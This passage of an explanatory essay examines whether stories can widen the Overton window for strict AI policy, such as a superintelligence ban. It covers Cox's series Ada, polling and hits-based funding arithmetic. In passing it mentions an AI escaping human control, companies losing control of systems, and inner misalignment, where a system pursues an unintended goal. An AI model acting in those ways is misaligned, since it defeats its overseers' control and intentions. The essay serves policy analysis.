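# Storytelling as a way to widen the range of acceptable policies on advanced AI

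## What the Overton window is and what counts as a story

The Overton window is the range of policies on an issue that a politician can support at a given time without seeming too extreme. Commentators use the term to explain why a government debates some options and never mentions others. Advanced AI here means AI at or beyond the level of today's most capable systems. Policy options for it go as far as a ban on building superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some people who worry about such systems, including the writer Elizabeth Cox, argue that novels, films and other stories can make people more willing to discuss proposals that sound strange. Others think that plain argument and organised politics work better, or that stories about superintelligence mislead policymakers. The disagreement is hard to settle because "moving the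 window" and "story" can each mean several things.

### Overton's model

Joseph Overton, senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s to address a practical problem. His colleague Joseph Lehman recalled in On the Media's *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy* that donors could see why they might give to a politician, but the Center found it hard to explain what difference its work made, because a think tank has no vote in the legislature. Overton spoke of a "window of political possibilities". His colleagues added his name after he died in a plane crash in 2003.

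The model orders the possible policies on a single issue. Nathan Russell (2006), in the Mackinac Center's earliest article on the idea for general readers, asks them to picture a yardstick standing on end, with the extreme policies at the two tips and every gradation in between. Overton ordered policies by how much government intervention each involves. Lehman (2009) explains that Overton ran the scale from bottom to top to avoid comparison with the political left and right. For education, the Center's web page on the model puts federal control of all schools at one end and no government role at the other. The policies that politicians champion, such as tax-funded school districts and charter schools, lie between.

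At any one time, only a band of neighbouring policies is politically safe. Russell's explanation comes from public choice theory, a branch of economics that treats politicians as self-interested people like everyone else. An officeholder who supports a policy outside the band risks losing the next election, so most stay inside it, even when a policy outside might be better. Politicians therefore choose within the band far more often than they move it. Lehman describes two exceptions: leaders with a rare ability to shift the window by themselves, and politicians who step outside it, look out of touch and face a hard campaign. Otherwise, on his account, policy change follows political change, which follows social change. Prohibition, one of the Center's examples of how far the band can move, was once federal law in the United States, but virtually no politician endorses it now.

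The account suits the people who wrote it, because it gives think tanks credit for laws that legislators pass much later. Its main example is the spread of school choice in Michigan, a cause the Center itself promoted. Laura Marsh, who criticised the model in The New Republic in 2016, told On the Media that Michigan did adopt several policies Overton had worked on, including private prisons. But she thought it "kind of absurd" to say that he had achieved this by himself, because his proposals fitted the state's politics and a larger network was pushing the same way.

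A novel did much to make the term famous. In 2010 the broadcaster Glenn Beck published *The Overton Window*, a thriller in which a public-relations man uses the model to manipulate the country. It sold 329,000 copies in six months, according to The New Republic. Lehman, writing for the Mackinac Center (2010), reported that his own appearances on Beck's programmes drew more than 25,000 people to the Center's special website. But the book also spread a different meaning of the term. One of its characters describes putting a "false extreme" at each end of a debate so that the middle looks moderate, and many commentators now use the term for that tactic. Lehman rejects this reading and says the model describes how ideas gain and lose acceptance, not a negotiating technique. Beck's thriller is a small example of a story that brought a political idea to a mass audience and also changed its meaning.

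### Shifting and widening

Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Where the 'Overton Window' Came to Life* describes Lehman showing a reporter the mock-up of a brochure with a moving part that Overton had planned. Numbers from 0 to 100 ran down a sheet of yellow legal paper, covered by a piece of plastic with a slot that showed only 30 to 60. Lehman slid the plastic until the slot showed 20 to 50. This shifted the window, so the policies from 20 to 29 entered it and those from 51 to 60 left. A longer slot showing 20 to 60 would have widened the window, because the same policies would have entered and none would have left.

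Russell's history of Michigan schooling contains some of each. In the 1980s, a politician there could safely support small changes to home schooling but not charter schools. The upper edge then rose until charter schools were safe to support. Later the lower edge rose too, and new restrictions on home schooling became risky to propose. Drunk driving in the United States is closer to a pure shift. According to the Mackinac Center (2025), society took a lenient view of it a few decades ago, but all 50 states now have tough penalties, and a proposal to weaken them would be wildly unpopular.

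For AI, the difference determines what a campaigner is asking for. The table below lists seven policies in order of how tightly they bind developers. In this hypothetical example, the window initially contains the second, third and fourth policies. The table then shows two ways the window could change to include a ban on superintelligence.

| Policy | Starting window | Window slid to reach the ban | Window widened to reach the ban |
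|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No rules specific to AI | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 2. Voluntary safety commitments by companies | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| 3. Mandatory reporting of risks and incidents | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| 4. Mandatory safety and security standards | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| 5. Government approval before release | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| 6. Temporary pause on more powerful systems | Outside | Inside | Inside |
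| 7. Ban on building superintelligence | Outside | Inside | Inside |

After the slide, a politician who proposes mandatory standards looks too lax to be taken seriously. The widening leaves that politician as safe as before and lets a colleague propose the ban. Getting a ban discussed only requires the strict edge to move, but making voluntary commitments indefensible requires the lax edge to move as well. A film that moved the strict edge might not move the lax one at all.

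A single line is also a simplification, because AI policies differ in more than strictness. In a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware, while Democrats were more supportive of government-led standards. One measure can therefore become safe for some politicians to support while another, about as strict, stays risky for them.

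### Attitudes, perceived norms and options

A voter might privately favour a ban on superintelligence, assume that the neighbours would find the idea cranky, and never have heard a candidate propose it. The voter's own view is a personal attitude. The guess about the neighbours is a perceived norm, meaning what a person thinks others believe or accept. The options that politicians put forward are a third thing. People who talk of moving the Overton window may mean a change in any of the three, and each can change without the others.

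The clearest measurement of a gap between attitudes and norms comes from climate policy. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 US adults to guess what share of Americans supported each of four policies, including a carbon tax and a requirement for fully renewable electricity. They compared the guesses with national polls that had used the same policy descriptions. Actual support ranged from 66% to 80%, while the average guesses ranged from 37% to 43%. Many answers clustered around 50% and 25%, which suggests that some respondents had little idea and chose a round number. But guessing around the midpoint cannot explain the whole gap, because the averages were below 50%. These data cannot show whether Americans misjudge each other on AI in the same way.

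Perceived norms matter because people act on them. *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* treats changing these perceptions as its own route to social change, and notes that they rarely match what people around us do. A novel that persuades a hundred thousand readers one at a time could leave each of them believing that hardly anyone else agrees. A hit film might change few minds but make a subject feel normal to bring up.

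Politicians also work from perceptions. The Mackinac Center says that they are limited by what is popular, "or at least their sense of it", and that sense can be wrong. Sparkman and colleagues cite earlier research in which many congressional staffers underestimated support for limits on carbon pollution in their own districts. They also say that perceptions of public opinion tend to lag actual opinion by decades, especially when opinion has moved recently and no law has changed to signal it. If so, a policy can stay off the agenda even after it becomes popular, because without a change in the law politicians may not notice that opinion has shifted.

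### No agreed measure

Overton's model doesn't specify where the edges of the window lie. The ideal measure would be how many votes a politician loses by endorsing a policy, but researchers and campaigners usually rely on polls, bills introduced, and statements by officials instead.

Answers to polls on AI policy depend heavily on the alternatives offered. When the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked voters to choose between pairs of policies, they preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But when the choice was between mandatory standards and a ban, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. Someone could therefore present a ban as mainstream or fringe by choosing which result to quote. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 US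 adults wanted superhuman AI either delayed until there is proof that people can control it safely, or banned permanently. This figure combines a conditional delay with a permanent ban, and the institute campaigns on the issue. These polls record attitudes, so they don't show what would happen to a senator who endorsed a ban.

Bills and public statements come closer to the options that politicians put forward, but a single bill shows only that one person was willing to sponsor it. A legislator with a safe seat can introduce a bill that would ruin a colleague's career. A bill with many sponsors from both parties who then keep their seats would be stronger evidence that the policy is inside the window. Also, if an analyst infers the window from what politicians propose, the claim that politicians stay inside it becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

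Neighbouring fields have not solved the problem either. *Acceptability of policies targeting dietary behaviours and physical activity*, a systematic review, covered studies whose methods and answer formats varied too much for their results to be pooled. It did find that people tend to accept intrusive policies more as time passes, so a law can shift opinion after it passes as well as depend on opinion beforehand. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) applied the term "Overton window" to language models and measured each model's window as the share of a two-axis political map that the model would argue for. The shares ranged from under 1% to 67.5%. The paper still noted a need for standardised metrics, and its measure concerns what software will write, which is very different from what a politician can support and stay in office.

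Marsh objects to more than how the window is measured. She argues that in a polarised country, Republican and Democratic voters have separate windows and no national one exists. Whether this applies to AI is partly an empirical question, and the AI Policy Institute found gaps of only two to six points between the parties on its main safety questions. Still, claims that the window moved should specify whose window they mean.

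Journalists also limit which views they take seriously. In a 1986 book on news coverage of the Vietnam War, Daniel Hallin, a historian of journalism, described three nested spheres: consensus, where reporters assume everyone agrees; legitimate controversy, where they try to stay neutral; and deviance, where they ignore or ridicule a view. Hallin's spheres concern what the press treats as open to debate, while Overton's window concerns what a politician can safely support, so newspapers could treat a proposal respectfully even when no candidate will support it.

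### What counts as a story

A story, or narrative, is a connected series of events involving characters, whether invented or true. A company, a government or an AI system can be a character, just as a person can, if it acts and things happen to it. Statistics, lists of risks and comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are not stories, though a history of the people who built the first nuclear bomb would be one.

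Stories include true anecdotes as well as novels and films. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after her daughter was killed, and an account of that death counts as a story. Lightner also lobbied for a higher drinking age and lower blood-alcohol limits, and the advocacy took decades, so it is unclear from the change in the law how much the story contributed by itself.

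The last kind, the scenario, is a dated, step-by-step account of how the future might go. It is written as a story but offered as a forecast or a test of plans. A scenario might have a company automate its own research in one month, a rival government steal the resulting system in the next, and a president decide by the end of the year whether to shut everything down. Readers can fairly fault a scenario if its events don't happen on time and an anecdote if it turns out to be false, but they can't fault a novel because its events never happened. Findings about one kind should therefore be applied to another with care. For example, an experiment in which people read about a real patient is weak evidence about how a film set in 2040 would affect its viewers.

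### Reading the size of an effect

Researchers who test stories mostly report results either in points or as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. Sparkman and colleagues report that the average guess at the share of Americans worried about climate change fell 22.7 points short of the true figure, or *d* = 0.92. Dividing 22.7 by 0.92 gives an SD of about 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

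Suppose ratings have that spread, and readers of a story rate a ban on superintelligence at 45 out of 100 on average, while non-readers rate it at 40. The 5-point difference is then *d* = 0.2, and the two groups' ratings overlap almost entirely. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader has about a 56% chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-reader, where 50% would mean no effect.

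The second unit is the correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things have no straight-line relation. To convert it, imagine two groups of equal size, each with an SD of 1, whose averages differ by *d*. Each average then lies *d*/2 from the overall average, so the gap between the groups adds *d*²/4 to the variance, which is the SD squared. The total variance is 1 + *d*²/4. Since *r*² is the share of the total that comes from the gap, *r*² = (*d*²/4)/(1 + *d*²/4), and solving for *d* gives:

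*d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²)

So a correlation of 0.1 is about *d* = 0.2, or 5 points on the scale above, and a correlation of 0.3 is about *d* = 0.63, or 16 points. The number of points depends on how much people differ. If they already agree closely and the SD is only 10, *d* = 0.2 is 2 points.

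## The view that stories bring strange ideas about the future into the accepted range

Elizabeth Cox argued for this view in November 2024 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do a lot of good. Cox spent years writing and editing educational videos at TED-Ed, TED's education arm, then founded Should We Studio, a small production company that makes work about the issues most likely to shape the future. Her interviewer, Keiran Harris, produces the podcast and also writes screenplays. He was friendly but pressed her on several points.

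### Cox's argument

Her reasoning runs in four steps:

1. Many of the ideas that will matter most to the future sound "weird and off-putting and very futuristic".
2. Because they sound that way, politicians and the public leave them out of discussion, so they lie outside the Overton window.
3. Stories portray such ideas again and again, and each encounter makes them more familiar. Cox calls this "deweirding".
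4. People become willing to discuss a familiar idea, and politicians can then act on it.

Cox also holds that getting an issue into the public consciousness is "essential to making progress on anything". That is too strong as a general claim, since governments change many technical rules that hardly anyone outside the industries affected notices. It is more plausible for a ban on superintelligence, which would cost powerful companies a great deal and which few legislators would back without public support.

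She says that stories "shift the Overton window", which she explains as widening what is acceptable for policy and palatable to the public. Most of her examples involve letting new ideas in, so she seems to mean widening.

The claim that repetition makes an idea more acceptable rests on the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, which psychologists have studied for decades. But repeated news items or speeches would also make an idea familiar, so the effect alone gives no reason to prefer novels and films.

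What becomes familiar also matters. A series with a superintelligent machine in every episode might make viewers more comfortable with building one. A writer who wants a ban to feel normal would have to portray the ban, with its inspectors, its treaty and the company that has to abandon a project. Cox mentions research in which films that portray stalking negatively lead viewers to judge it more harshly. Mere exposure would predict the opposite, so those viewers must have picked up the films' attitude to stalking as well as the idea of it.

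The strength of Cox's claim depends on what she means by a story. In Clearer Thinking's *A story can change the world* (2025), a later podcast interview, she told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that she considers evidence on its own to be a story, and that stories are "almost every way humans exchange information". By that definition, polls, legal briefs and lectures are all stories, and an idea could hardly reach the public without one. Greenberg objected that a spreadsheet becomes a story only when someone selects the facts and puts them in order. Cox's claim is worth testing only if a story needs characters and events, because then only some ideas reach the public through stories.

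Cox's own history fits the claim about repetition well. She told Harris that a single work rarely changes what someone does, and that people usually need another push later. *World of Tomorrow*, a 2015 animated short in which a clone from the future visits a little girl, got her interested in the ethics of new technology. A few years later she made a TED-Ed video on the obstacles to whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software. The last push came from a book of argument, Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, about threats to humanity's survival. She decided to start her studio after reading it in early 2020.

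### Why ideas about the future often fall outside the window

An idea about the future can be important without being strange, although Cox says that important ones lie outside the window "almost by definition". *Hits-Based Giving*, which explains the method of the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, describes how the charity March of Dimes paid for Jonas Salk's polio research despite scepticism from the scientific establishment. The vaccine transformed the future, yet no politician would have looked extreme for wanting one. Other important ideas are merely dull, such as policy on stabilising the economy, which Holden Karnofsky described in 2016 as "enormously important but quite esoteric" when writing for the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy.

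Still, there are good reasons why ideas about future technology often start outside the accepted range. People judge a danger partly by whether they remember anything like it. People whose town flooded last spring will pay for a flood wall, but nobody remembers a superintelligence escaping human control, so a politician who wants to prevent it has to ask voters to act on a danger they have only heard described. *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes* describes this difficulty in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Its author was sympathetic to worries about AI but struggled to picture a catastrophe, and found that colleagues, friends and family had the same trouble.

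Policies for future technologies also tend to lack an organised constituency. Many of the people who would benefit are not yet born, and most of the others don't know they would benefit, while the companies that would lose money are well aware of it. An officeholder therefore gains few votes by supporting such policies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests building a constituency from people who already have complaints about AI, such as its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health, and argues that mobilising them would create "policy demand" for structural measures against AI risks. If that is right, campaigners could win support for strict rules without first making superintelligence a familiar idea.

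Vocabulary is another obstacle, because a public that lacks the words for a proposal can't easily argue about it. Harris complained that Cox's cartoon about gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows, explained the term in one sentence and mentioned CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, as if every teenager knew it. Fiction has supplied some of the words people need. Max Harms, a novelist who also researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), points to "doublethink" and "thoughtcrime" from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. But non-fiction supplies words too. Cox credits *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, a long and rather dry book, with spreading the term "surveillance capitalism".

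Whoever speaks first also faces ridicule. Suppose the first senator to call for a ban on superintelligence loses four points of support at the next election, the fifth loses one and the twentieth loses none. Even if all twenty privately favoured the ban, each would do best to wait for the others. Cox told Greenberg about Ida B. Wells, a campaigner who didn't wait. In 1895 she published *The Red Record*, an investigation of lynching in the American South. It drew attention abroad and put pressure on the US government, but leaders of both the civil rights and feminist movements shunned her for refusing to compromise. Cox concluded that the right ideas also have to come at the right time, which limits how much a writer can do by persistence alone.

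These obstacles are common but not universal. Export controls on AI hardware and software, for example, could affect which country leads in the technology, and majorities of both parties' voters told the AI Policy Institute that they support them. Governments have restricted weapons exports for generations, so the proposal has a precedent, established terms and officials who know how to carry it out. People also overestimate how often great ideas are ridiculed at first, because they enjoy retelling those cases and have little reason to retell the ones where an idea was calmly adopted.

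An idea can also be familiar but still unacceptable. Cox made an episode about paying people to donate a kidney, a policy that seems perfectly sensible to her. She expected it to provoke viewers anyway, because everyone knows the joke about selling a kidney to pay for something. The resistance comes largely from a moral objection to selling organs, and hearing about the idea more often may not weaken that objection.

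### Most excluded ideas are bad ones

Even if most important ideas began outside the Overton window, most ideas outside it could still be unimportant. Most proposals that no politician will support are unpopular because they are unworkable, cruel or silly.

Suppose people put forward 1,000 ideas about technology policy, and 20 of them are both important and good. Suppose also, in line with Cox's view, that strangeness keeps 18 of those 20 outside the window. If 931 of the other 980 (95%) are outside too, then 18 of the 949 excluded ideas, or 1.9%, are important and good. The share among all 1,000 ideas is 2%, so someone who learns that an idea is outside the window should be very slightly less hopeful about it than before. If only 60% of the other ideas were outside, the share among excluded ideas would rise to 3%, which is still low. The result depends on how much more often good ideas are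 excluded than bad ones, and Cox offers no estimate of that.

Karnofsky saw the same danger in philanthropy. A funder who looks for exciting projects that nobody else supports may end up funding ones that others rejected "for good reasons". His remedy was to rely on people who know a field extremely well. Fiction has no such safeguard, and a gifted writer can make a bad idea feel normal as easily as a good one. Cox accepts this. She read Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* at 15 or 16, embraced its individualism, and now thinks the book influenced her for the worse.

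Cox and Greenberg discussed a harder case, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a lyrical non-fiction book about the harm pesticides do. Cox credits it with leading fairly directly to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Greenberg replied that some critics blame it for discouraging the use of the pesticide DDT against malaria, and so perhaps causing many deaths, though he didn't claim to know whether they are right. Cox answered that the Department of Agriculture and the farming industry were suppressing evidence of harm at the time, and that almost any effort to improve the world can have unforeseen consequences. That is a fair defence of Carson, but it also means that a writer who makes an idea acceptable has to be right about it, and can't treat its strangeness as a sign of its value.

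### What *Ada* tried to do

Cox's main attempt to apply her argument is *Ada*, an animated series with five episodes of about 11 minutes each. Its release date on TED-Ed's YouTube channel was 28 January 2025, according to Animation Magazine's *Future Quest* (2025). Ada is a recent graduate who works in a public library under a grumpy boss. Every episode begins and ends in the library, and in between she imagines living in a changed world. The episodes cover civilisational collapse, kidney donation, artificial wombs, AI and gene drives. According to the animation site Skwigly, one of the show's questions is whether to create superintelligent AI, and the show won awards at two festivals.

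The series leaves viewers to decide which technologies to accept. Cox wanted people to "engage with weird stuff in a real way", and Ada usually ends an episode less sure of herself than when she began. The episode on gene drives moves from the usual question of whether humans may ever play God to whether they might have a duty to. Cox does want to convey that society should develop policies, ethics and institutions for a technology in proportion to what it invests in the technology itself. This open-ended approach partly answers the objection that stories can spread bad ideas, since a viewer who has watched Ada weigh a proposal is better able to reject it.

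Cox hopes the episode on artificial wombs will reduce the disgust that many people feel and show that existing reproductive technology already raises the same ethical questions. She wrote the AI episode with partly informed sceptics of AI safety in mind, and wanted it to show a "boring apocalypse", in which everyone means well, the uses of AI are mundane and things go badly wrong anyway. So she wants one episode to make viewers more comfortable with a technology and the other to make them more worried about one. Familiarity alone could hardly do both, so much of the effect has to come from the plots.

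Many of Cox's artistic choices follow from her theory. To reach people who dislike science fiction, she avoided its usual look and sound. She banned a hands-on-hips pose that kept appearing in the early drawings because she thought its cutesy sassiness would put off women in particular. Harris doubted that she had settled on an audience. He said the tone suggested young viewers, but the science sometimes assumed considerable knowledge, and viewers who didn't understand the concepts wouldn't be able to follow the plot. Cox agreed that the gene-drive episode had been the hardest to free of jargon, but she resists designing a work around a narrow audience.

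Her evidence for choosing a story over a plain explanation came from *The Demon of Reason*, an earlier TED-Ed series in which a demon travels through history correcting logical fallacies. She had previously tried to interest people in media literacy with games and jokes about clickbait, but few watched. By her recollection, the series got two or three times as many views. This suggests that a character can attract an audience, but the series also differed from the previous attempts in other ways, and view counts don't measure whether anybody reasoned better afterwards.

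Cox says she most wants to reach viewers in their teens or early twenties with "lots of passion, little power". Some of them may go on to work in a laboratory or a ministry, as she went on to run a studio. Their effect on policy would then come years later, which is a serious drawback for anyone who expects the important decisions about advanced AI to be made soon.

### Reaching many people or one powerful person

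Harris said a story might matter by having a small effect on a great many people, as he thinks the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* did, or a large effect on one powerful person. His example of the second was President Reagan, who watched the nuclear-war film *The Day After*. Cox added President Nixon, who read Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain*.

Changing policy by reaching many people fits Overton's model, in which politicians follow changes in society. But even a widely seen film may barely move national opinion. If 10 million people in a country of 250 million adults see a film about superintelligence, and it raises their support for a ban by five points on a scale from 0 to 100, average national support rises by only 0.2 points, because just 4% of adults saw it. That is too small a change for politicians to notice. For the film to change what is safe to say, its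 influence has to spread beyond its audience, through conversation, news coverage or a general belief that everyone has seen it. A smaller audience might also matter more than its size suggests if it is concentrated in a few marginal districts.

A story can change a president's mind without widening the Overton window. Presidents can order a review or open a negotiation on their own authority, and the public may never learn what prompted them. If the story converted one of the rare leaders who can shift the window themselves, it could both influence that leader's decisions and widen the window. But writers can hardly plan for this. Harris assumed that the makers of *The Day After* wanted to reach the general public and weren't thinking of changing the president's mind.

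Harris suggested that writers could therefore think of themselves as a portfolio. If 1,000 people write science fiction that bears on the future, one of them may reach the right reader, and the rest have still added to what that reader might have come across. Cox liked the idea and connected it to repetition, since a writer may add one more exposure without "moving the needle" single-handedly.

Stories may change what people accept either through a few independent successes or through repeated exposure. If each work succeeds or fails on its own, as in a portfolio, a funder should look for a few exceptional projects. But if acceptance comes from repeated exposure, the film that gets the credit might have failed without 20 forgotten ones before it. That would favour funding many ordinary projects on the same theme, and evaluators would be wrong to call the early ones failures.

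### The hits-based defence

Harris defended storytelling by saying that perhaps only one story in 100 has a big impact, but a big enough success can make up for the rest, as one successful company can make up for a venture-capital firm's failures. Cox agreed that storytelling would be "a bit hits-based". The term comes from Karnofsky's 2016 essay, where he wrote that Open Philanthropy was open to work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

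The defence is sound as arithmetic, so what matters is how large a success has to be. Let *p* be the chance that a project succeeds, *V* the good that a success does, and *B* the good that the same money would do elsewhere. If failures do nothing, the project breaks even when *p* × *V* = *B*, so:

*V* = *B*/*p*

If one project in 100 succeeds, that success must do 100 times as much good as the money for one project would have done elsewhere. In an example Coefficient Giving uses to illustrate its method, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths is worth the same as a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. By the same reasoning, to match either grant, a $1 million film with a one-in-100 chance of success has to do as much good when it succeeds as preventing 50,000 early deaths.

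That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table below, the share of credit is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the story. If a film's share of credit for a new law is a tenth, the law must be worth ten times as much for the film to break even as it would if the film had full credit.

| Project | Cost | Chance of success | Share of credit | What the outcome must be worth, in deaths prevented |
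|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | $1 million | 1 in 100 | All | 50,000 |
| Film, longer odds | $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | All | 500,000 |
| Film, shared credit | $1 million | 1 in 100 | One tenth | 500,000 |
| Novel | $50,000 | 1 in 100 | All | 2,500 |

The costs here are illustrative, but Cox says that novels are much cheaper experiments than films or television, since one person can more or less write a book alone. On this estimate, novels are attractive if their odds of success are close to those of films or television. She also thinks that a book usually has to become a film or a series to have a lasting place in the culture, which would add back some of the cost.

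Failures may also do harm. If each failed film did damage equal to 50 deaths, for instance by making the subject look ridiculous, a success would have to be worth 54,950 deaths prevented instead of 50,000. Bad luck is a bigger practical problem. If each project independently has a 1% chance of success, a funder who pays for 100 of them has a 37% chance of no successes (0.99^100). The funder would need to pay for about 300 projects to reduce that chance to 5%.

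People who fear that AI could kill everyone may find even the higher thresholds easy to meet. With about 8 billion people alive, a story that cuts the chance of human extinction by one part in 160,000 saves 50,000 lives in expectation. Nobody could measure a change that small. Stakes that high also raise the value of a good lobbyist or researcher just as much as the value of a good film. A film about AI should therefore be compared with other work on AI, and the size of the catastrophe is not a reason to prefer the film.

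The comparison with venture capital fails because investors eventually find out which companies made money and can learn from that, while a film-maker may never find out whether a film changed anything. Nobody has shown that one story in 100 succeeds, and Harris offered the figure only as a "maybe". The success rate is uncertain even for philanthropy in general. *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, a post from the effective altruism community, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 for it. Karnofsky acknowledged that his examples of great successes might reflect survivorship bias, because people tend to forget failed projects.

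Coefficient Giving sets a stricter standard than Harris's version of the idea does. It suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer safer projects. It also declines to fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. A studio could meet that condition by naming in advance the legislators, the policy and the change it expects, but a goal like "getting people to think about AI" would be too vague.

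### Cox's own doubts

Cox raised several of the problems herself. When Harris asked whether they should distrust a conclusion that made their dream job a good way to help the world, she said they should "definitely be suspicious". She had planned to become a doctor, and she joked that effective altruism, the movement behind the forum and 80,000 Hours, had given her an excuse not to, since enough capable people already compete to be doctors. In her defence, she said people in creative careers have to question their motives more than most, because the pay is poor and relatives keep asking whether they are sure. That kind of scrutiny tests whether someone really wants to write, but hardly tests whether the writing does any good.

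She also acknowledged that even a film-maker whose work ends up on Netflix usually sees no more data than the public does, which is almost none. She considers the studies of storytelling "all-right" at best and accepts that some may not replicate. She looked for research on which kinds of story work better, but everything she found was too specific to use. She is also a little sceptical when famous people say a particular book inspired them.

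Before *Ada* went online, Cox's evidence about its effect came mostly from festivals, where she sat at the back and watched the audience. At one screening, two people in front of her argued about artificial wombs while the credits rolled, and she was delighted. This was the right thing to look for, since her theory predicts that people will become willing to discuss such subjects. But people who go to animation festivals are unusually open to odd ideas, and a conversation between two of them at a screening doesn't show what either would say at work. Cox planned to track views, retention and mentions after the release. She added that low numbers wouldn't necessarily mean a lack of impact, because success in media involves so much luck. That may well be true, but the numbers can't test a project's impact if high ones count in its favour and low ones don't count against it.

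Harris and Cox also saw a limit to what stories can do. Harris asked whether a film had ever reversed a firm opinion of hers, and neither could think of an example. Cox believes that such reversals are rare in any medium and that stories have the most influence on subjects people haven't yet thought about. If so, stories about an AI policy are likely to have more effect before the parties take sides on it.

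### How other advocates differ

Harms, whose novel *Crystal Society* is about an AI, puts less weight on famous cases than Cox and Harris do. In a 2025 essay he lists plenty of them but argues that most of fiction's influence comes through "countless small nudges" that nobody can trace. His evidence mostly concerns people's careers. Several readers told him that *Crystal Society* alerted them to the risks of AI, and some researchers credit a Harry Potter fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, with drawing them into the field. Recruiting researchers can matter a great deal, but a book could do that without making a policy safe for a politician to support.

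He cautions that for every person who chose a career because of a story, several others chose theirs for practical reasons or by chance. He adds that his own love of *Dune* and his belief in using technology to transform human beings might both stem from his temperament, in which case the novel did not cause the belief.

Harms supports the anecdotes with general reasons to expect fiction to persuade. Readers argue less with a character than with an essayist. A thriller holds their attention for 300 pages, and he has met many laypeople who finished *AI 2027*, a long scenario about the near future of AI, but would never have read a technical paper half its length. An author can assume an answer to a disputed factual question and explore what follows. Stories also appeal to people's sense of what is cool, exciting or funny. These reasons explain, as Cox's argument does not, why stories might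 have more effect than the same number of speeches.

His remaining reason is the conjunction fallacy, the habit of judging a detailed account more likely than a general one that includes it. "An AI company loses control of a system" can't be less probable than "an AI company loses control of a system in March after an engineer ignores a warning", because every case of the second is also a case of the first, but the detailed version often feels more believable. If fiction persuades partly through this error, readers' confidence in a vivid plot is weak evidence that it could happen. Harms makes this point himself, and warns that nearly everything that makes fiction persuasive works equally well for falsehoods. He once assured a stranger at a party that Disney didn't own Disney World, because he had picked up the idea from a science-fiction novel.

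For this reason he expects more accuracy from writers than Cox does. He complains that almost no fiction about AI reflects current technology, and that the machines in recent stories mostly behave like odd humans. In *Red Heart is Now Available*, Harms presents his thriller about China and artificial general intelligence as an attempt to do better, with current alignment theory worked into the plot.

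*AI Fables*, a 2023 proposal by another fiction writer, stays further from persuasion. Its author describes himself as "allergic to propaganda" and doesn't want stories that deliver conclusions such as "alignment research is great". He prefers short tales that each teach one idea, which readers can use to reach their own view. Old stories about genies already convey outer misalignment, in which a system does exactly what people asked for but not what they wanted. He hopes someone will write an equally simple tale about inner misalignment, in which a system pursues a different goal from the one its training was meant to instil. He would be content whether or not readers who understood both ideas came to support strict rules on AI.

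The replies showed how hard it is to choose the lesson. Yudkowsky objected to genie stories, although he had written some himself. He argued that they imply people can at least give a superintelligence a definite wish, which nobody can reliably do with present methods. Another reader answered that such stories still teach the importance of getting the wish right. Damon Sasi, who had helped develop the proposal, wanted a character who works on a threat to the world while leading an ordinary life among people who find the worry a bit strange. Of these suggestions, his addresses the problem of perceived norms most directly, because it would show readers how someone might raise the subject at dinner.

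Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum have mostly asked for realism. Some blame the *Terminator* films for making the danger look silly, and hope that a believable story could undo the damage. *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes* asked for sketches of about 500 words, each with a powerful but limited AI, a plausible reason for releasing it and an account of what went wrong. The AI was to be limited so that the sketches could win over readers who doubt that human-level AI is possible. One reply called this the wrong thing to work out, because most of the risk probably lies in events that wouldn't make a clear story. It quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom on "good-story bias", the tendency to overestimate how likely a future is when it would make a good film, because it feels familiar. Cox relies on the same familiarity to make strange ideas acceptable to discuss.

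## The view that plain argument and organised politics work better than stories

Many people who want strict rules on AI would rather state the danger directly, or organise the voters and officials who could act on it, than make the idea familiar through fiction. They disagree about how bluntly to speak, whom to approach, and whether anyone can move the Overton window on purpose.

### Saying the alarming thing

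Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners treat belief in the danger as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious threat that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies acknowledge. Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest thing the other guests would say was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

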